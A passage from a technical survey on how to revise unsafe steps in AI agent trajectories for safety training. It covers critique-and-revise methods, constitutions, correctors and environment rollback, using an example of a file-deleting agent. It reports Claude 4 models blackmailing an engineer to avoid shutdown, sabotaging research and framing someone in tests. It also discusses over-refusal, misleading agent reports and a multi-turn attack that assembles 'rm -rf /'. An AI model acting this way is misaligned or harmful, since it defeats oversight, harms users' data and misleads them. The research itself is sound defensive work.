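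It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents themselves. The main text lists GPT-4o as both evaluator and reflector, in which case GPT-4o may overlook a flaw in its own advice and then miss it again when evaluating. But an appendix describes the reflector as the agent's own base model. According to the appendix, the reflector has no information about the task's risks, but its prompt includes the expected outcome, which is almost the answer in the notes' example. The paper reports that over 80% of actions were safe after five rounds of reflection, and some of that success may come from this hint.

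### Giving the same model a clearer view of the task

Dai and colleagues get safe steps from the agent's own model without any critique. Their August 2026 paper defends agents against attacks that spread a harmful task over several turns. For example, an attacker asks for a function that returns "rm -rf", then for another that returns "/", and then asks the agent to join the two outputs and run the result, which deletes everything on the machine. Neither function looks dangerous by itself, and the last request doesn't mention what they return.

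To produce a training target, Dai and colleagues give the same model a plain statement of the whole task, with the same system instructions and tools. This makes the harm much easier to see. They sample several responses and keep those that are safe, that the agent's software can execute and that end the harmful task. They pair one of these with the original history, in which the attack is still split into pieces.

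The plain statement serves the same purpose as a criticism and is also kept out of the training context. It avoids the problem of privileged information because the original history already contains everything in it. For the drive run, a comparable statement would be that the agent is about to permanently delete a folder of contracts without knowing whether anyone must keep them, all of which follows from h_3.

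Dai and colleagues also correct only what the model gets wrong. If the model already ends the run safely when given the original history, they don't correct it. If it makes the right decision but doesn't end the run in a form that the software recognizes, they train only on the ending. They train on the whole target only when the decision was wrong.

They also tested whether it matters which model writes the targets. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, they compared that model's own targets with targets from three other models, using 30 harmful tasks. No attacks succeeded with the model's own targets, one succeeded with targets from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, four with targets from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11 with targets from Kimi-K2.5. None of the four sets made the agent refuse harmless tasks.

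This supports having the agent's own model write the new step, but the setup is unusual. Instead of fine-tuning the agent, Dai and colleagues train a small add-on that inserts eight vectors into the model's input before each action. Eight vectors may be too few to reproduce another model's style, whereas ordinary fine-tuning might be able to. All the targets are also refusals, so the experiment doesn't test steps that continue the task safely.

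### Correcting the reasoning before the agent acts

Thought-Aligner and MirrorGuard correct an agent's reasoning while the agent runs. Both train a separate corrector model and leave the agent unchanged. At each step, the corrector reads the agent's latest reasoning before any action runs and returns it either unchanged or corrected. The agent then writes its action from that version. This keeps the action consistent with the reasoning, and the agent still handles the details of its tools.

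*Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a corrector, Thought-Aligner, on about 74,000 examples. Four large models acted as agents on generated tasks, labeled each thought as safe or unsafe, and suggested corrections. Human annotators then found the earliest unsafe thought in each run and wrote a safe version with as few changes as possible. In more than 33,000 of the examples, the original thought is already safe and the target is an exact copy. The corrector trains on these first to learn to leave safe thoughts unchanged.

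On ToolEmu, the 7-billion-parameter version raised the average safety rate across six agents from 55% to 95%, and the average helpfulness rate from 28% to 33%. GPT-4.1 was the only agent whose helpfulness fell, from 24% to 19%.

*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The unsafe runs were generated in a text simulator that keeps track of files and windows, so no harmful action reached a real computer. When a judge model found an unsafe thought, another model rewrote it with a template suited to the risk. The template for illegal content is a firm refusal, while the one for irreversible system operations has the agent stop and ask. The rewritten thought must also have the agent check the evidence first, such as a web address or a file's metadata.

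MirrorGuard cut the unsafe rate of UI-TARS, ByteDance's computer-use agent, from 66.5% to 13.0% on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. On 39 harmless tasks, it caused false refusals 5% of the time, averaged over six agents. Thought-Aligner caused them 62% of the time, but it was trained on text-based tools and had to work from written descriptions of the screen. The comparison therefore shows more about how a corrector behaves outside its training domain than about which method is better.

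A developer could use the same data to train the agent itself by removing the faulty thought from the input and making the corrected thought and new action the target. The results so far show that agents act more safely when another model corrects their reasoning, but not whether an agent would learn to reason that way without the corrector.

### Refusing, asking or inspecting

The reviser also has to decide how far the new step should go toward completing the task. Here are three possible replacements for step 3 of the drive run. None of them mentions the legal hold, because the agent didn't know about it yet.

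| Choice | New reasoning | New action |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "Permanent deletion can't be undone, so I won't delete anything from this drive." | End the run and tell the user that the drive is still full |
| Ask Dana | "Nobody has opened contracts-2024 for 14 months, but someone may still need it, and I can't undo a permanent deletion." | Ask Dana whether the company still needs the folder, and wait for the answer |
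| Inspect the folder | "Removing contracts-2024 would free enough space, but I don't know whether the company has to keep it." | List the folder's contents and read its retention settings |

Refusing would teach the agent to treat deletion as forbidden. Refusal would be right if the request were harmful, but this user has an ordinary problem that the agent could solve in other ways. Many examples like this would teach the agent to over-refuse, which means declining or stopping when an action is permitted and safe.

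Asking Dana would teach the agent to get approval before doing something irreversible. But Dana only receives the report and may know nothing about legal holds, so a quick "yes" would lead to the same deletion. The agent might also learn to ask people for facts it could quickly look up.

Inspecting the folder would teach the agent to find out what it doesn't know and then carry on. This is probably the best choice here, since it takes little effort and leaves every option available. It doesn't prevent the deletion by itself, though, because the agent still has to act on what it finds. If the drive doesn't show legal holds in the folder's settings, the agent may mistake an empty result for permission. In that case, it should ask whoever manages the company's records.

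In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells an agent to upload code to GitHub, a site for sharing code. With MirrorGuard's correction, the agent inspects the files first, finds a sensitive folder and doesn't upload it. But inspection isn't reliable yet. In the benchmark's GitHub tasks, the two agents the researchers examined in detail still behaved unsafely 41% of the time with MirrorGuard.

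Training data should also include cases where the agent was too cautious. Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter corrector that works like Thought-Aligner, but they also gave it examples of mistaken refusals in which the corrected reasoning resumes the authorized work. With this corrector, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, up from 28.7%, and still blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine. With Thought-Aligner, it completed only 32.6% of the authorized tasks.

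Across ten agents, the corrector raised completion of these authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 points and blocking of the disguised unauthorized ones by 5.4 points. This shows that agents can refuse less often without becoming less safe, although GPT-5.5's safety score across all four types of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Yang and colleagues designed the training data around the same distinction as the benchmark, which probably gave their corrector an advantage over Thought-Aligner.

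For the team drive, a matching example would start with an agent that refuses to delete a folder of temporary files, even though the user has given permission. The corrected step would delete the folder without asking anyone.

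## Revising against a written constitution

Refusing, asking and inspecting would all be safe replacements for the deletion at step 3, so the reviser needs a standard for choosing among them. A developer can leave the choice to the model's judgment or write the standard down as a constitution, a statement of principles that the critic and reviser use. A written standard should make thousands of revisions more consistent, and other people can read and dispute it.

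### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published the method in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless chat assistant without having people label harmful replies. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests, and had it correct itself:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
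2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of two instructions, one for a critique and one for a rewrite.
3. The model criticizes its reply. In the wifi example, it writes that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrites the reply in light of the critique.
5. The cycle repeats with a newly drawn principle until there are four revisions.
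6. The researchers attach the revised replies to the original prompt, leave out the critiques, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the result.

They did this for 182,831 prompts, which gave more than 730,000 revisions. To keep the model useful, they mixed in about 270,000 ordinary helpful replies. (A second phase then used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two replies, but it involved no revising.)

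The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements. Bai and colleagues scored the replies with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each round, while helpfulness scores fell. Using more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. It was less helpful than either.

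Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and having the model rewrite its reply directly. Small models did better with a critique, but for large ones it made almost no difference. Many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful. In chat, a model can turn tips on shoplifting into advice against it without identifying exactly what was wrong, but an inaccurate critique is more likely to cause a bad revision of a tool call. If the critique of step 3 said that the agent had misread the quota, the reviser might have it read the quota again and still delete the folder.

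Because principles were chosen at random, a revision could also follow one that didn't fit the request. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the reply says that theft is illegal and suggests food banks. The fourth critique, apparently written under a principle about young children, says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for them. Nothing in the request suggests that a child wrote it, but the final reply no longer mentions the law. Such mismatches are fairly rare when most of the principles cover similar ground, as these do. They would be more common with principles for tool calls, since a principle about payments doesn't apply to a deletion.

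Each of these revisions covered only the model's last chat reply, even when the prompt included earlier turns of a conversation. None of the model's replies had changed anything outside the chat.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles with a much more detailed constitution in January 2026, and its model Claude still uses the principles to critique and revise its responses during training. The new document, *Claude's Constitution*, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favors good judgment over strict rules and gives reasons for the rules it keeps.

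### Teaching Claude Why

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues provide the best evidence that such revisions can affect agents. They were trying to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios that gave an agent tools, a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, some models went as far as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use.

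The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 22%.

They first trained the model on good behavior in very similar dilemmas. Claude wrote the scenarios, and a judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts cut the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model from Claude's usual training worked even less well.

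Next, they sampled the responses with an added instruction and removed it before training, much as other methods delete the criticism. The most effective instruction described an agent that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and works openly within established rules. The agent may argue loudly against an unjust rule but leaves the final decision to humans. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

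The assistant behaves well in both sets of transcripts, but its explanations differ. In one example sampled without the instruction, an agent that assesses damaged ship propellers could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer on its goals and the rival's safety record, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example sampled with the instruction, another agent could alter performance data. It explains that this would be falsification, calls the metric unfair and plans to raise the problem through proper channels.

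A good action with a thin explanation can teach several different lessons. In its work on a method called model spec midtraining, Anthropic similarly argues that demonstrations may not determine how a model should generalize from them. For example, a model trained on an example of an agent leaving the contracts-2024 folder alone might learn to check whether anyone needs a folder, or just to avoid large folders.

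Kutasov and colleagues then built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In these chats, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The pipeline has six stages:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
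4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by making the user's message less tidy.
5. Sample a reply under an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude reread the whole transcript with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to match it as closely as possible.

The table compares the results. "Dilemmas" are the scenarios that resemble the test.

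| Training data | Size | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, filtered for good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas, sampled with the best added instruction | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Dilemmas, sampled with an added instruction | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice chats, all six stages | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice chats without stage 4 | – | 2% |
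| Advice chats without stage 6 | – | 19% |

The advice chats worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, even though they used one twenty-eighth as much data. The final rewrite accounted for nearly all of the gain. Without it, the rate was 19%, not much better than with no added training. The difference from skipping stage 4 was within the margin of error.

The size of that effect is surprising because the replies from stage 5 were already sampled with the constitution in mind. An added instruction was enough for the dilemmas but not for the advice chats. Perhaps data that differ more from the test need better explanations to have the same effect, though the experiments don't show whether this is true. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, yet it generated the data that nearly eliminated the problem.

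The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution. Removing stage 6 removes both the rewrite and the constitution that guides it, and no version had Claude rewrite its reply without the constitution. The evidence is therefore stronger for rewriting in general than for rewriting against written principles. The comparison also doesn't show whether a separate critique helps, since Claude reviews and rewrites the reply in the same stage.

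In one published advice chat, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude suggests acting automatically when a measure is easy to reverse and has little impact, and waiting for a person when the measure could seriously disrupt service, but it declines to choose a threshold. The lesson might carry over to agents because an agent could apply the same reasoning to its own tool calls.

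The improvement extended beyond the three scenarios. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on advice chats scored best overall on misbehavior, ahead of those trained on the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases that closely resemble a test can make the test less useful for detecting a problem that remains elsewhere.

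Two other methods helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Claude also reviewed and rewrote drafts of these documents against the constitution. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based reinforcement learning brought a small further improvement, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks.

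### What the results mean for revising steps

Claude rewrote replies in advice chats, and only the test involved an agent using tools. The results show that rewriting chat replies can change what a model does as an agent, but they don't show that rewriting unsafe tool calls would work as well. Claude also rewrote every reply, good or bad, so the experiment doesn't test whether a critic can find the step that should change.

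The failure also differs. An agent that resorts to blackmail has usually considered the ethics and decided that its goal matters more, whereas the agent in the drive run doesn't check whether anyone needs the contracts. Training that agent to weigh its obligations may not help if it never notices that it has one.

Still, the results give developers a reason to improve an agent's explanation even when its action is already safe. For example, if a revised step archives contracts-2024 just because archiving is cheaper, the reviser could add that someone may still need the folder and that archiving keeps it recoverable. Anthropic had turned off Claude's extended thinking in these experiments, so the explanations that mattered were in the visible replies. The experiments did not test whether better private reasoning would have the same effect.

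Other research gives less reason to expect broad generalization. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice chats is compatible with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tested them on a limited set of situations. Their filtered dilemmas also generalized poorly, with little effect even on a very similar test.

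OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* presents more directly conflicting evidence on training on documents. The model it tested scored roughly the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, and didn't test revised replies, so the result casts more doubt on the documents and stories than on the advice chats.

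### What a critic needs to judge a tool call

Bai and colleagues' principles mostly concern the content of a reply. Under one of them, the model looks for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its last reply. The tool call at step 3 contains little more than a delete command and a folder name, so a critic looking for offensive or dangerous text would find nothing wrong. The critic needs principles about permission, reversibility and other people's data to judge the call.

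A constitution should specify who can authorize an action. Under Askell and Carlsmith's scheme, Claude acts on instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users, and trusts them in roughly that order. Instructions in tool results or shared documents count only as information. In the drive run, the words "safe to delete" in a file wouldn't authorize the deletion. Dana's approval wouldn't either, unless the user had given Dana that authority.

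Askell and Carlsmith also recommend more caution toward instructions that loosen Claude's default limits than toward those that tighten them. A similar approach would make sense for notes the agent finds on the drive. It could respect a note that says "do not delete" without checking who wrote it, because keeping unneeded files usually does little harm.

The constitution should also explain how much a general request authorizes. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A request to free space clearly allows the agent to delete something, but it doesn't allow the agent to delete any folder it chooses.

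An agent needs to be more certain before it takes an action that can't be reversed. If it archives the wrong folder, someone can move the folder back, but a permanently deleted folder can't be recovered. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* recommends human control before high-stakes decisions. In its example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software, and the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files in its working directory without asking but by default needs approval to modify code or systems. That default is simple to enforce, but it treats a small edit much like a permanent deletion. A constitution can make finer distinctions, but the critic also needs the tool's documentation, because "delete" may mean moving a file to the trash on one drive and removing it permanently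 on another.

People other than the one giving the instruction may have a stake in the data. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview" and to consider other people's interests. A folder of contracts on a team drive isn't entirely within one user's purview, since colleagues and the other parties to the contracts may rely on it.

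Some of these principles should probably be firm rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept rules where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability especially important, and permanent deletion seems to qualify. But they worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when it doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about helping. An agent trained to ask before every deletion could learn something similar. Including the reason for a rule may reduce that risk.

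### Applying two principles to the drive run

Here are two sample principles for an agent that manages files:

- **Permission:** Take an action that can't be undone only if someone with the authority to approve it has approved that specific action, because nobody can correct it afterward.
- **Other people's data:** Before changing or removing data, find out who relies on it, because the user may not be the only one.

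The critic first has to decide which principles apply. Bai and colleagues drew principles at random. Kutasov and colleagues started with a principle and generated a scenario to test it, so they knew which section of the constitution was relevant. A critic reading an existing run starts with the action instead. CAST, for example, has a model retrieve the company rules that apply to each step. With two principles, the critic can check both. With a long constitution, it could retrieve principles by type of action, such as deletions or payments, though it would miss violations of any principle it failed to retrieve.

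At step 3, the critic should use only h_3, the history before the deletion, which doesn't include the legal hold.

| | Permission | Other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts in h_3 | The user asked for more space but didn't approve deleting contracts-2024 permanently | Nobody has opened the folder for 14 months, but the history doesn't show who relies on it |
| Critique | The agent treated a general request as approval for an irreversible action | The agent assumed that an unopened folder was no longer needed |
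| Revised action | Ask the user to approve the deletion | List the folder's contents and read its retention settings |

Both principles lead the critic to flag the deletion, but the permission principle suggests asking the user instead, while the second suggests reading the folder's settings. Asking the user doesn't change any data, and reading the settings doesn't do anything irreversible, so the critic would have no reason to revise either replacement under the other principle. If principles are drawn at random, as in Constitutional AI, the first one drawn could therefore decide which replacement the agent learns.

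A priority rule would make the choice consistent. The constitution could require the agent to look up what it can easily find with its tools before asking a person. In the revised step, the agent would then inspect the folder, and it could ask for approval later if deletion still seemed reasonable. The user would then have better information for the decision.

The developer should also test the principles on sound steps. Steps 1 and 2 of the drive run only read information, so they pass. Deleting a folder of temporary files should also pass if the user has approved it and the history shows that nobody needs the files. If the second principle instead prohibited removing anything that others might rely on, the critic could object to almost any deletion on a shared drive, and its revisions would teach the agent to refuse too often.

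Neither principle covers the misleading report at step 5, because sending a message to Dana doesn't delete or change any data. The constitution would also need a principle on honest reporting, so that the critic could object to the missing warning about the legal hold.

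## How much of the trajectory to regenerate after an edit

If the reviser replaces the deletion at step 3 of the drive run with an inspection of contracts-2024, the 55% quota reading and the report to Dana become false. The reviser also has to remove the old result of step 3 ("Deleted. Warning: legal hold overridden"), but nobody knows what the inspection would have returned because it was never run.

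After editing a step, the developer can keep or regenerate the suffix, the part of the trajectory that follows that step. Keeping it takes no extra compute but can put false observations into the training data. Regenerating it takes more model calls and usually an environment to run the agent's actions in.

### When the old suffix still holds

An old suffix is valid if every observation in it is what the environment would still return after the edit. Let k be the edited step and a′_k the new action, and let E(a_1, …, a_t) be the observation that the environment returns after the actions a_1 to a_t. The suffix is valid if, for every step t after k,

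o_t = E(a_1, …, a_{k−1}, a′_k, a_{k+1}, …, a_t)

If the environment is partly random, an old observation can be kept as long as it is as likely after the edit as it was before. The observation at step k needs replacing whenever the tool call at that step changes.

The condition holds in a few common cases. If the reviser changes only the agent's reasoning, the environment receives the same actions and returns the same results. If the old and new actions both only read information, the later observations also stay true. The last step has no suffix, so the misleading report to Dana is the easiest step in the drive run to correct. Removing a harmful action is much harder, because the harm was usually a change to the environment that later steps may have read. Replies from people are observations too, so if the revised step asks the user a question, the user's next message in the old record was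 an answer to something else.

Before keeping the original suffix, the developer has to check that its actions still make sense after the edit, as well as that its observations are still true. Suppose the reviser corrects the misspelled register search in the variant of the drive run with a trash folder. A search changes nothing on the drive, so the later observations are all still true. But the corrected search finds the legal hold, so the record now shows an agent that reads about the hold and trashes the folder anyway, which makes it a worse training example than the original run.

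Leaving the observations out of the loss doesn't fix a false suffix, because the agent still learns to write its next steps in response to them. For example, if the agent only runs an inspection and the observation that follows shows a quota of 55%, the agent learns to report a success that its actions didn't produce.

### Six ways to finish the record

The table compares the options for a 20-step run with an edit at step 12, assuming that any new run also ends at step 20. The model call counts include calls by the agent and the reviser, along with the 20 from the original run if there was one, but exclude the critic's calls.

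| Option | Model calls | Actions executed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End at the revised step | 21 | 20 | No example of what to do next |
| Keep the old suffix | 21 | 20 | Later observations may be false |
| Roll back and re-roll | 29 | 29 to 40 | The environment must be restorable |
| Splice in the end of a successful run | 29 or more | 29 or more | The two parts may not fit together |
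| Rewrite the whole record | 21, one of them very long | 20 | The model may invent tool results |
| Revise before execution | 21 | 20 | The critic must check every action without hindsight |

Ending the trajectory at the revised step takes little compute and can't introduce a false observation. AutoSafe builds its examples this way, from the history and one safe action. But a trajectory that ends there leaves the new action untested and doesn't show the agent what to do after it finds a legal hold in the retention settings. A capable agent may not need to be shown, but a weaker one might learn to start safely without learning to finish the task.

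Keeping the old suffix, meaning the steps after the edit, requires no regeneration and is reasonable when those steps are still valid. A developer could automate a cautious version by labeling each tool as read or write, and keeping the suffix only if the edit leaves the tool call unchanged or replaces one read call with another. A model would still have to check that the later actions make sense.

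Rolling back returns the environment to its state just before the edited step. A model then generates new actions from there (a re-roll), so the new observations are real. For the 20-step run, this takes one call for the revised step and eight for steps 13 to 20.

Either the agent or a stronger model can write those eight steps. Lauffer and colleagues have an expert model take over at a randomly chosen step and finish the run, after converting the history into the expert's format. Li and colleagues tried a similar handover in their version of DAgger and moved it later as training went on, so the agent handled more of each run. They also tried choosing at every turn whether the teacher or the agent would act. A stronger model is more likely to finish well, but it may lead the run into situations that the agent wouldn't reach by itself. If the agent finishes the run, it reaches those situations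 by itself, but it may do something else unsafe, so the critic has to read the new steps too.

In *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), a teacher model reviews the agent's actions every K steps to limit how much work one bad step can spoil. If the teacher finds a harmful step, the software returns the browser to the state before that step, the teacher supplies a corrected action, and the agent continues from there. "Harmful" here means harmful to the task, such as opening the wrong page or getting stuck in a loop. On WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of web tasks, the method collected 977 successful runs and 9,183 training examples.

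A larger K means fewer reviews but more wasted steps. In the 20-step run, reviewing every five steps would not catch the error until step 15, so four steps would be discarded and the run would take 24 model calls and five reviews. Reviewing every step would take 21 calls and 20 reviews, while reviewing only at the end would take 29 calls and two reviews.

However, every step executes before the teacher sees it, so on a real drive the folder would already be gone. The method can also let a rejected branch continue and keep it if it completes the task, because an action the teacher dislikes may lead to another good solution. For safety data, keeping such branches would be a mistake unless the final check also covered safety, since the original deletion would pass any check that only measured free space.

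### Splicing in a better ending

A developer can take the ending from another run that went well instead of re-rolling from the edited step. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds such runs with a tree search. The agent tries several actions from the same point and plays each one out, which produces good and bad runs that share a beginning. The agent then reads a bad run and marks the first action it considers wrong.

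The finished record has four parts:

1. the beginning that both runs share;
2. the bad run from the split up to and including the marked action;
3. a remark that admits the mistake, picked at random from ten that the researchers wrote;
4. the good run from the split to the end.

The agent learns to produce the remark and the good steps, with the bad steps only as context.

This record may violate the validity condition, because the observations in the good run come from an environment where the bad steps never happened. Suppose the bad run deletes the folder contracts-2024 and the good run archives it. In the spliced record, the agent deletes the folder, admits the mistake and then appears to archive the folder, which no longer exists. Yuan and colleagues assign the spliced record the same reward as the good run, which is right only if the bad steps changed nothing that the good run needs.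 Their environments are an online shop, a text-based science lab and a crafting game. In the shop, at least, an agent can usually recover by searching again.

Leaving out the bad steps solves the problem, because the good ending then follows the state it started from. But the result is an ordinary successful run, like a re-roll from the split, so the model can no longer learn recovery from it.

The search also takes a lot of extra compute unless the developer needs many runs anyway. Yuan and colleagues generate four candidate actions at each point and use eight continuations to estimate how good a position is. In the 20-step run, one estimate after a new step 12 would take up to 64 more calls.

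### Rewriting the whole record

A model can also write an entire new record, including the tool results. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repairs runs this way with a method called AutoTraj. The agent answers math and general-knowledge questions by running code and searching Wikipedia. Of the 20,000 runs collected on 10,000 questions, about 14,000 had a wrong answer or scored poorly for quality. A larger model had to silently find the problems in each flawed run and then write a better run "from scratch".

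Gong and colleagues kept a new run if it reached the known answer and scored well on a formula that penalizes hesitant wording, length and repetition. About half of the repaired runs passed, and these 7,178 runs made up 55% of the fine-tuning data.

None of those checks covers the tool results. The repair prompt requires each result to appear in a marked block, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the tools ran during the repair. If they didn't, the model generated the results itself, and an invented search result that led to the right answer would have passed the checks.

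The repaired runs barely improved fine-tuning. The average score on four benchmarks was 28.84 with them and 28.77 without them, although the paper calls the difference significant. They were more useful for training a reward model, which was trained to score each repaired run above the original. Removing that model's reward from the later reinforcement learning lowered the final average from 34.95 to 28.97.

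Inventing results is riskier on the team drive than in arithmetic. A model can often predict what a short program will print, but it can't know what is in a private folder. It might write that the retention settings show no restrictions. Or, because it has read the old record, it might have the agent discover the legal hold in those settings, even if the real drive doesn't list holds there. The agent would then learn to trust a check that doesn't work. Executing the corrected trajectory avoids this, and Yin and colleagues do so where they can.

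### Revising before the action runs

CAST avoids both rollbacks and false suffixes because its critic checks each action before it runs. In the 20-step run, the agent writes the first 12 steps, the reviser replaces step 12, and the agent writes the last eight, so only the rejected action is discarded.

However, the critic has to check all 20 proposed actions without hindsight. This method also can't repair an unsafe run that a developer already has.

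Checking every action can hurt an agent's work if the critic raises many false alarms. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the guard model AgentDoG review each action of an engineering agent and reject any it considered unsafe. GPT-5.4 did much worse with this review than without it, while the review made little difference for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. False alarms are a likely explanation, because one version of AgentDoG recognized only about a quarter of safe examples as safe in StepGuard's tests. The experiment measured task completion while the agent was running, but a critic like this would also put needless revisions into training data.

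### Restoring the environment

Regenerating a trajectory from step 12 requires the environment as it was after step 11. Developers can restore it by replaying the earlier actions, loading a saved copy or simulating the tools.

Replay needs no special storage. In *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reset the environment and rerun the earlier actions in order. For the 20-step run, replay takes 11 extra actions but no extra model calls, because the actions are already in the record. It works if the same actions always lead to the same state, which may not hold on a shared drive, where a colleague may have added files since the first run. Replay also repeats side effects, so if step 4 sent an email, the recipient gets it twice.

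The system also limits how many steps the agent can go back at once, so a rollback can stop short of the earliest error. That may be acceptable for an agent trying to finish a task, but in safety data it could leave the unsafe action in the trajectory.

A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment. *SetupX* (2026), a system for agents that install software, saves the agent's container (an isolated computing environment) before trying a fix. The copies form a stack, so the agent can go back several copies if an early fix causes trouble later. Restoring a snapshot can be fast. In the household simulator that Lee and colleagues use, it takes about 0.1 seconds, while a model takes about five seconds to judge whether the restored state is safe.

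The agent's context has to be rewound to the same step as the environment. Otherwise the agent may remember deleting a folder that exists again. AgentRewind saves both at each step. When it rewinds, it undoes later file edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It copies earlier tool results from its log instead of rerunning the tools, so it doesn't resend emails.

With simulated tools, as in AutoSafe, a language model makes up each observation. The state exists only in the text and in any notes the simulator keeps, so rolling back means deleting everything after the chosen step, and no real system can be damaged. But the simulator has to keep its observations consistent with earlier actions, for example by showing more free space on the drive after the agent archives a folder but not after it only inspects one.

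Some effects can't be undone. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it doesn't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. A payment may be refundable, but a message can't be taken back once Dana has read it. Files permanently deleted from the real drive are lost unless someone has a backup.

After a real incident, a developer could build a test drive with a 41 GB folder, a legal hold and a quota of 96%, and run the agent again there. But the record doesn't contain everything the agent might now look at. The original agent never opened contracts-2024, so the developer would have to invent its contents. If that would take too much guesswork, ending the trajectory at the revised step is safer.

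### SafeBranch

SafeBranch (Lee et al., August 2026) is the most complete example of rolling back for safety. Its agent is a 32-billion-parameter model that sees images of a simulated house and chooses one action at a time. The tasks come from IS-Bench, a benchmark of household chores with programmed safety rules.

In one run, the agent has to clean a dusty fan. It turns on the sink, wets a paper towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. A rule blocks the action before the agent carries it out. The critic, GPT-4o, advises turning off the fan first. The agent does so, then wipes the fan safely.

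Later in the same run, the agent declares it is done while the sink is still on, which breaks a rule about the final state of the house. The critic then reads the whole run and decides where the new steps should begin. Its instructions distinguish three kinds of hazard.

| Kind of hazard | Where the new steps begin | Team-drive equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A final action is missing | After the last step | The agent leaves the folder in a trash that will soon empty |
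| Something is in the wrong place | At the step that put it there | The agent archives the contracts in a public folder |
| The agent chose the wrong action | At that action | The agent deletes the folder permanently |

The critic goes further back only if a later repair can't remove the hazard. In the sink example, the agent turns off the sink at the end, and every earlier step stays valid. This keeps regeneration short, but it teaches the agent to turn off the sink before finishing rather than as soon as it has wet the towel. No final action would undo a permanent deletion, so in that case the critic goes back to step 3.

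After the rollback, the agent sees the critic's feedback and writes the repaired action itself. It then continues the run, and the rules check the new steps too, which tests whether the repair worked. In 390 of the 743 candidate repairs, the danger depended on something earlier in the run. The agent avoided the same hazard in only 255 (65%) of those new runs. A developer who ended the record at the revised step would have missed the 135 runs where it didn't.

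Each preference example consists of the history, the original unsafe action and the repaired one, without the critic's feedback or the continuation. The rules triggered 853 times in 608 runs, 268 times before an action and 585 times at the end. After filtering, 475 pairs from the training tasks remained.

Rolling back produced usable pairs 5.2 times as fast as ordinary sampling with the same computing budget. With ordinary sampling, the developer has to run the agent repeatedly and hope that a safe run and an unsafe run split at the right step.

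Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on the repaired actions. They then used preference training, which makes the repaired action more probable relative to the unsafe one in the same situation. They tested the agents on 32 other tasks.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.656 (21 tasks) | 0.031 (1 task) |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.594 (19 tasks) | 0.219 (7 tasks) |
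| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 0.594 (19 tasks) | 0.281 (9 tasks) |

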